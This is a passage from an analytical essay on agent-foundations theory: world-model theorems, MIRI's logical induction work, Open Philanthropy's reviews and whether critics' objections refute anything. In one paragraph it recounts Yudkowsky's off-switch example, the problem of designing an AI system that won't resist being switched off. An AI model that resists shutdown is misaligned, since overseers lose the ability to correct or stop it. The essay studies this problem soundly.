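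Harwood and colleagues therefore ask how much a specialist, an agent that is optimal for one reward function, reveals about its environment. They assume an observer who initially treats all possible environments as equally likely. If the environment has n states and m actions, the agent's policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits. Describing that environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy provides only about a fortieth of a bit for each one, far less than a full model would require.

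Another criticism is that the theorem assumes uniform competence. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for a suboptimal agent that bases its choices only on its goal and the current state, no value of δ below 1 can hold for goals of every depth, because small faults add up. An agent that does 1% worse than the best at each stage of a task has 37% of the best possible chance of completing 100 stages, and about 0.004% for 1,000. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it makes it less realistic to expect an increasingly accurate model from the same agent by setting it deeper goals. The agents in Lu and colleagues' proof are also at a disadvantage because they can't remember which sub-goals they have completed, as many of these goals require.

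Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's competence separately for each transition between states. For the transitions that pass, they prove a limit on the error that shrinks roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck in loops. The researchers gave these agents explicit models to plan with, so the experiment tests whether the method finds the accurate parts of a model, not whether competent agents must have one.

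Other extensions make the assumptions more realistic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that sometimes choose at random and environments they can only partly observe. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average over a set of test goals, which helps explain why the 2025 experiment worked. But the theorems about recovering probabilities, both Nayebi's and those of Richens and colleagues, still assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes permanent shutdown and irreversible mistakes.

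### Having a model and using it

Suppose a ferry can leave harbour only at high tide. Anyone who knows this can work out the tides from the ferry's timetable, even though the timetable doesn't calculate them. Similarly, an agent could be an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and situation. The procedure would recover accurate probabilities from the table even though the agent never makes a prediction. Richens and colleagues accept this limitation, writing that they have proved that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

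The person extracting the model also has to know that the agent is competent. If a bad robot always switched when r was 3, the procedure would give the door a 30% chance of opening. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is always a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Their own test of competence requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input. This is a problem for using the theorem in AI safety, because Richens and colleagues hope to extract models of environments that people don't understand, where nobody may know the best possible success rate, against which δ is measured.

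Richens and colleagues offer an alternative that doesn't require the agent to be right about the world. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if the model is false. This would be useful for learning what an agent expects, but it assumes the agent has a model, which was the claim in question.

Researchers can also look inside a system. They find a part of a neural network that seems to represent something, such as the position of a piece on a board, then alter it and see whether the system acts as though the piece had moved. Richens and colleagues warn that using this test to show that an agent has a model may be circular, because it assumes that the agent will respond sensibly to the change. That is a good reason not to assume this in a proof about all agents. But an experimenter studying one system doesn't have to assume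 it, because the test can show whether that system responds sensibly.

Nayebi's theorem about memory draws a conclusion about an agent's internal state from its behaviour. Suppose two equally common pasts look the same to an agent now, but a bet has a 70% chance of winning after one and a 30% chance after the other. The agent must bet for or against. If its memory is the same after both pasts, it will bet the same way and be right 50% of the time on average, when it could have been right 70% of the time. An agent that is right more than 50% of the time must therefore store something different in each case. This shows that the agent has the information and that its behaviour depends on it. But, as in Wentworth's theorem, the agent could store the information as a colour.

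Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take the opposite approach and treat the model as partly a matter of interpretation. They prove that whenever an agent can keep itself and its environment within some set of acceptable states, an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to it. Suppose a thermostat turns its heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C, and the temperature rises or falls by one degree at each step. While the heater is on, the observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20°C, and while it is off, at 20 or 21°C. These beliefs are always true and change in a way that fits the thermostat's readings.

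The theorem applies to every regulator that meets this definition, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and, unlike Conant and Ashby, do not conclude that designers must start by building a model. They stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer could attribute different ones. The title of the 1970 paper is therefore true on this reading but no longer implies anything about how a regulator works inside.

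Theorems since 1970 have brought the word "model" closer to its ordinary meaning. Under Conant and Ashby's definition, even a rule for doing nothing counts as a model, whereas Richens and colleagues recover actual probabilities and bound the error in them. They did this by adding a condition missing from the informal claim, that the agent can achieve many different goals over several steps. The example of thermostats suggests that the claim needs this condition. There has been less progress on the word "contain", because a theorem about behaviour can't distinguish an agent that plans with a model from a table that lists the same actions.

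It may also be unclear what a model found inside an agent is a model of. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with one hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random, another leaves it alone, and the agent gets a noisy reading after each step. The longer the agent leaves the bit alone, the more evidence it can gather, so a full model needs infinitely many states to represent every degree of confidence. But the paper's example controller never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row, so a finite model can predict everything that happens under this controller. Someone who found the finite model in a trained system might mistake it for a model of the whole environment, even though it gives no predictions for what happens if the agent leaves the bit alone for longer.

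## Whether the critics' objections are counterexamples

Most of the critics discussed so far accept the proofs. Someone could still argue, in three steps, that they have refuted something.

1. Researchers offered each theorem as progress on an informal problem.
2. Critics have described cases that the problem covers and the theorem handles badly.
3. The informal claim is therefore false, although the proof is correct.

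Counterexamples work well against sweeping claims. Conant and Ashby's title is about every good regulator, and people who cite the coherence theorems make claims about any agent, so a single exception is enough to refute them. Counterexamples are harder to use against MIRI's theorems, because MIRI's researchers rarely claimed to have solved a whole informal problem, and many objections to their work don't describe a specific case.

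### What MIRI claimed in advance

Before Open Philanthropy's reviews, MIRI sounded more confident in public than in private. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) called *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on delayed feedback "perhaps our most significant results from the past year". Each paper dealt with one subproblem, and MIRI said it could now solve each subproblem in isolation.

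In private, Nate Soares sent Open Philanthropy some rough forecasts of how its reviewers would rate the papers.

| Paper | Reviewers and question | Bad | Meh | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | Outside experts | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Advisers, on progress by MIRI's own standards | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Advisers, on importance for AI risk | 45% | 35% | 20% |
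| Delayed feedback | Outside experts | 35% | 57% | 8% |

These numbers are forecasts of other people's opinions, not an admission that the papers achieved little. Soares expected most outside experts to find the mathematics correct but to be unsure whether it was difficult, what problem it addressed and how it helped. He also wrote that he would be very surprised if an adviser who understood both the result and MIRI's reasons for caring about logical uncertainty still thought the result irrelevant. So he was fairly confident of the bridging claim, and mainly doubted that reviewers would see why it was true.

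One reviewer did question the bridging claim for the paper on delayed feedback, which was that the paper would help with designing reasoners that notice how often sentences of a certain kind are true. The reviewer reasoned that if the forecaster faces only one kind of computation, results keep arriving, and a simple method that waits for them will eventually learn the right frequency. If it faces several kinds, it needs information to tell them apart, and the reviewer thought the paper's model provided little except timing. Soares replied that the forecaster can also see each program's number, and only has to learn to predict the computations that are predictable. But the guarantee still requires one of the forecaster's experts to be ideal, which makes the theorem narrower than the informal description suggests.

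Eliezer Yudkowsky set a different standard in an email that Open Philanthropy also saw before the reviews. He wrote that progress in AI safety mostly looks like progress in conceptual clarity. His example was an off switch. At first, people only joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Later they realise that nobody knows how to design an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Stuart Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent to whether anyone uses the switch. Yudkowsky wrote that this proposal "completely failed to work", but he still counted it as a lot of progress because people who had seen it knew there was a problem to solve. He was even suspicious of difficult proofs, since he expected the techniques that eventually work in real systems to have simple cores that take about three paragraphs to explain.

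By Yudkowsky's standard, a proposal can fail as a solution and still be progress. Similarly, the pupils in Lakatos's dialogue learned about tunnels and ring-shaped faces from a conjecture that turned out to be false. So the first step of the critics' argument may be true without supporting the third. Critics need a more specific claim to refute than that a theorem is progress.

### Honest scope and monster-barring

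When a critic complains that an algorithm is too slow, a researcher may answer that nobody meant it to be practical. This may accurately describe the researcher's original claim, or it may be monster-barring, in which the researcher redefines success to exclude the complaint.

MIRI's modest claim about speed is an honest statement of scope, because Soares made it before the critics objected. He said in his replies to the reviews that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, which on its own would be a little suspicious. But in July 2015 he had already written in *MIRI’s Approach* that the point of formal understanding "is not to run the resulting algorithms". He gave the example of Deep Blue, which used Shannon's concepts without searching every possible game.

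In their introduction, Garrabrant and colleagues also call their method a partial solution and list its main drawbacks. They wrote this before nostalgebraist criticised the paper, but after Open Philanthropy's reviewers had made similar complaints about the two earlier papers. The timing is therefore weaker evidence here, though listing a method's faults beside its theorems is very different from what Delta does in Lakatos's dialogue.

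Timing can't show whether a reply to critics is monster-barring when the same people made a modest claim and an ambitious one together. MIRI's announcement of *Logical Induction* describes the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical. It also points out that Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction doesn't cover uncertainty about mathematics, and adds, "Logical induction closes this gap." This is a fair description if the gap was the lack of any comparable theory for mathematical sentences, but the gap is still open if it was that nobody knew what probability a reasoner with limited time should give to a particular sentence. A defender who uses the first meaning to answer critics and the second to explain why the result matters would be monster-barring, even though both meanings were available from the start.

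A reader could easily choose the second meaning when reading the announcement's example about the Ackermann(n,n)th digit of π. Ackermann's function grows so fast that, in the usual version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is physically too large to write out. MIRI wrote that if these digits are hard to predict for large n, a logical inductor will learn to assign about 10% probability to the claim that such a digit is a 7. This is a fair summary of the theorem. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee sensible answers about the fourth or fifth digit on the list, which a reader might naturally expect.

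Another check, suggested by Lakatos's complaint about Beta, is whether a restriction comes from the proof. The restriction to efficiently computable traders does, because the construction has to list the traders. A restriction added only to exclude an embarrassing case doesn't explain why the theorem holds elsewhere.

A restated claim should also remain falsifiable. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later explained that logical induction was meant as a step towards understanding what good reasoning is, so that developers are not "flying blind". It was not meant to let engineers verify that a system makes no reasoning errors. He compared AI researchers to people trying to build a space rocket before anyone had invented calculus. His explanation agrees with what Soares wrote in 2015, so it isn't a retreat. But it is hard to test, since almost any correct theorem adds something to somebody's understanding.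 Yudkowsky's example is easier to test, because we can check whether people who know about Armstrong's proposal avoid a mistake that others make.

MIRI also made one ambitious claim that it did not weaken. *MIRI's Approach* proposes that researchers look for problems they couldn't solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had a Jupiter-sized computer and only wanted it to make as much diamond as possible. Soares thought solving these problems would help people design safer AI software whatever its architecture. He identified this as the controversial part of MIRI's approach. It is a general claim about the world, so a kind of AI system that none of the solutions helped make safer would be a counterexample.

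### Objections that do not describe a case

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. In explaining the decision, it assessed MIRI's progress separately from the relevance of its research to reducing risks from AI. Reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from one paper that impressed its outside reviewer and another that divided opinion. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers mostly doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial to reducing risks from AI, though Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance particularly tentative.

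Neither answer is a counterexample to a theorem or its bridging claim. A theorem's difficulty doesn't determine whether it captures its problem. However, the advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which bears on the claim that MIRI's solutions would help with any architecture. This was a forecast in 2016, but today's leading systems rely on deep learning, so there are now cases to examine. Soares's claim, though, was about concepts rather than algorithms, and it is difficult to show that a concept has helped nobody.

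Some reviewers thought the problems MIRI studied would never arise in practice. One reviewed paper was about agents that reason by proof and need to trust other agents that do the same, which Löb's theorem makes difficult. An adviser expected real agents to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it was useful. If so, a theorem about proof-based agents could capture its problem perfectly, but few real systems would have that problem.

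The same adviser suggested getting around the difficulty by starting with Peano's axioms, adding the assumption that whatever they prove is true, and repeating this step on each enlarged system, 100 times in all. An agent using the final system can trust a successor that uses the one before it, and this can continue for 100 generations. Soares agreed that such methods help in a sense, but he didn't think they addressed the underlying problem. MIRI saw the trouble with self-trust as a symptom of something missing from existing theories of reasoning, and it was not planning to run agents like this.

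An objection of this kind can become a counterexample if someone makes a broad enough claim. If someone claimed that no reasoner can trust itself, people would be a counterexample, since most of them more or less do. Soares raised this example himself and said that MIRI wanted to formalise the intuition behind it. *Logical Induction* does this to some extent. Roughly speaking, a logical inductor that currently doubts a sentence still gives it a high probability on the assumption that it will later find the sentence likely. The theorem also covers sentences designed to cause a paradox. Let φ be "in the future I will think φ is less than 50% likely". If the inductor will later give φ at least 50%, then φ is false, so on that assumption the inductor gives φ a very low probability. The example of human self-trust showed that the obstacle was specific to reasoning by proof, and it helped to guide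 the search for a better theory.

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave about a 20% chance that this research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached maturity and they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% because he thought other approaches were more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped engineers design or repair a real AI system. He also counted the work's lack of support among AI researchers as evidence against it. He considered the reply that he thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers supported it. But he held that opinion mostly because he had talked to a few philosophers who had evaluated the theory seriously,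 and he had no comparable reason to be confident in the wider research.

Soares replied that AIXI, one of Dewey's examples, had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He thought Shannon's and Turing's work and Bayesian probability were better precedents. This is a reasonable answer, but those theories are famous because they succeeded, and failed formalisations are much easier to forget.

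Dewey's 10% is an estimate of how likely a research programme is to be useful, and it could be right even if every bridging claim in the field is true. His point about engineers comes closest to a counterexample because it concerns real systems, but the theory had no effect in those cases, and a counterexample requires one where the theory gives the wrong answer. Dewey still supported the research and thought MIRI was about the right size to continue it.

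### Whether there is anything to capture

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a more general objection in 2018. He thought that intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than momentum, and that many people who were enthusiastic about agent foundations assumed the opposite. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write down a simple equation for a particular organism's fitness, because it depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its environment.

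One reply was that fitness does have a mathematical definition, roughly an organism's expected number of descendants, which biologists use in mathematical models. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thought rationality was probably closer to fitness but didn't see this as a reason to stop. Biologists needed the theory of evolution even though fitness is messy, and he wanted a similar theory for agents.

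Ngo then narrowed the objection to ideal cases. He argued that nobody discovered evolution by asking about the fitness of an organism with arbitrarily many children, and that "perfect fitness" may not mean anything. "Perfect rationality" might be meaningless too. Demski answered that *Logical Induction* moves away from perfect rationality because it describes how a reasoner with limited resources improves. But he described the general approach as starting with idealised rationality and trying to "drag it down to Earth", and Ngo doubted that this would make much progress if the starting point was incoherent.

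Another participant argued that we should expect good reasoning to be complicated because better algorithms often are. The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, more complicated methods take about n^2.8, and still more complicated ones take about n^2.4. When n is 1,000, these are about a billion, 250 million and 16 million steps, ignoring constant factors. The reply was that the ordinary method is simple and already runs in polynomial time, which is enough for many theoretical purposes. A theory of what all competent reasoners have in common might therefore be simple even if the best reasoners are not.

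If Ngo was right about perfect rationality, bridging claims about an ideal reasoner would fail because there would be no definite notion to capture. But his comparison only gives us a reason to expect counterexamples. A critic would still have to find one, such as the result that a logical inductor's limiting prices fail its own criterion. In 2025 Ngo wrote that he now endorses something close to the view he had criticised. This shows how much his argument relied on judgement, unlike the calculation that V − E + F is 4 for a cube with a cubical hole inside, which nobody is likely to change their mind about.

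### Whether Lakatos's scheme applies

Some defenders might accept that critics have found awkward cases but deny that these refute anything. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Alex Altair explains that researchers in this field want to understand a real phenomenon, unlike mathematicians, who may study any axioms they like. But the agents they study don't exist yet, so they work mostly by proving theorems, whereas scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for its laws.

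Lakatos's dialogue begins with a conjecture, but research in agent foundations often begins with a question, such as what an agent is, and a question can't have a counterexample. When a critic asked how the theory could be tested, Altair replied that after a little over three years there was no theory with strong claims yet, so there was nothing to check. On this account, an awkward case only shows that a definition needs more work.

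This is a good defence of unfinished research, but if the research makes no claim that could be refuted, it also makes no bridging claim that could be true, so it hasn't captured the informal problem. The defence doesn't apply to *Logical Induction*, which states an exact criterion and argues that it captures part of good reasoning. The contrast with Lakatos is also smaller than it looks, because his pupils begin with a conjecture about polyhedra but agree on what a polyhedron is only after arguing about many cases.

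Altair compares the field to the study of computation before computers, and suggests that Turing wanted to build better computers and developed his theory without experiments. Commenters replied that Turing's 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair admitted to not being very confident about the history. Whatever his purpose, Turing could check his definition of computability against functions that people already knew how to calculate. The equivalent for a theory of agents would be to check it against people and existing AI systems, as one of Altair's critics demanded.

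Another critic compared agent foundations to string theory, a branch of physics that deals with energies far beyond the reach of experiment. Altair rejected the comparison and said the aim was a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. One participant offered as an example their prediction that large language models, without extra training, would approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictions reasonably well. A test apparently bore this out, though the participant called the evidence very loose. If such predictions become more exact, observations will be able to refute them, so the theory can have empirical counterexamples as well as mathematical ones.

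*Traps of formalization in deconfusion* (Adam Shimi, 2021) gives a reason to look for counterexamples before a theory is finished. "Deconfusion" is MIRI's term for making a muddled concept clear enough to work with. Shimi writes that researchers are tempted to write down a quick mathematical definition and study that, because proving things feels more like real work than discussing intuitions. They may never check whether the definition fits the original concept. Shimi made this mistake with a definition of goal-directedness until John Wentworth pointed it out. Shimi recommends trying to falsify each definition and returning often to the intuitions and applications behind it.

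Shimi adds that the standards of pure mathematics can mislead. An elegant definition is worse than a messy one if it leaves out a crucial detail, and a theorem need not cover every possible space if only ordinary three-dimensional space will ever come up. Shimi gives the opposite advice to philosophers and social scientists, who may formalise too little. In the comments, Wentworth recommends testing a definition on at least three applications that are as different as possible.

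Logical uncertainty has at least three such applications: judging how far to trust a run of conjectures that keep turning out to be true, assigning a probability to one remote digit of π, and deciding whether to keep calculating when there is a deadline. Logical induction does well on the first, at least eventually. Its theorems don't give a probability for the chosen digit, and its algorithm doesn't address when to stop calculating. The last two applications are useful counterexamples to the idea that the criterion covers all of logical uncertainty, but Garrabrant and colleagues never claimed that it did.

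### What each objection refutes

The main objections to the theorems have different targets, and some would leave every theorem and bridging claim intact even if they were right.

| Objection | What it counts against | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold in the proof of Lemma 7 was random | A step in a proof, since repaired | Local counterexample |
| An agent with a preferential gap can avoid exploitation | The claim that any agent must maximise expected utility or be exploitable | Global counterexample |
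| Every policy is Pareto optimal | Using Pareto optimality as evidence of intelligence | Counterexample to a bridging claim |
| A rule for doing nothing can count as a model | Reading "model" in Conant and Ashby's theorem in its ordinary sense | Counterexample to a bridging claim |
| Some rearrangements of a goal are much less realistic than others | Reading "most reward functions" as "most goals AI systems will have" | Counterexample to a bridging claim |
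| A logical inductor's early prices can be arbitrary | Using the theorem about π to price one particular digit | Counterexample to a bridging claim |
| A logical inductor's limiting prices fail the criterion | Using the criterion to judge a single sequence of prices | Possible heuristic falsifier |
| The logical induction algorithm is too slow to run | A claim of practicality that Garrabrant and colleagues did not make | Not a counterexample |
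| Real AI systems will not reason by proof | The importance of the informal problem | Not a counterexample |
| Other research would reduce risk more | The decision to work on the problem | Not a counterexample |
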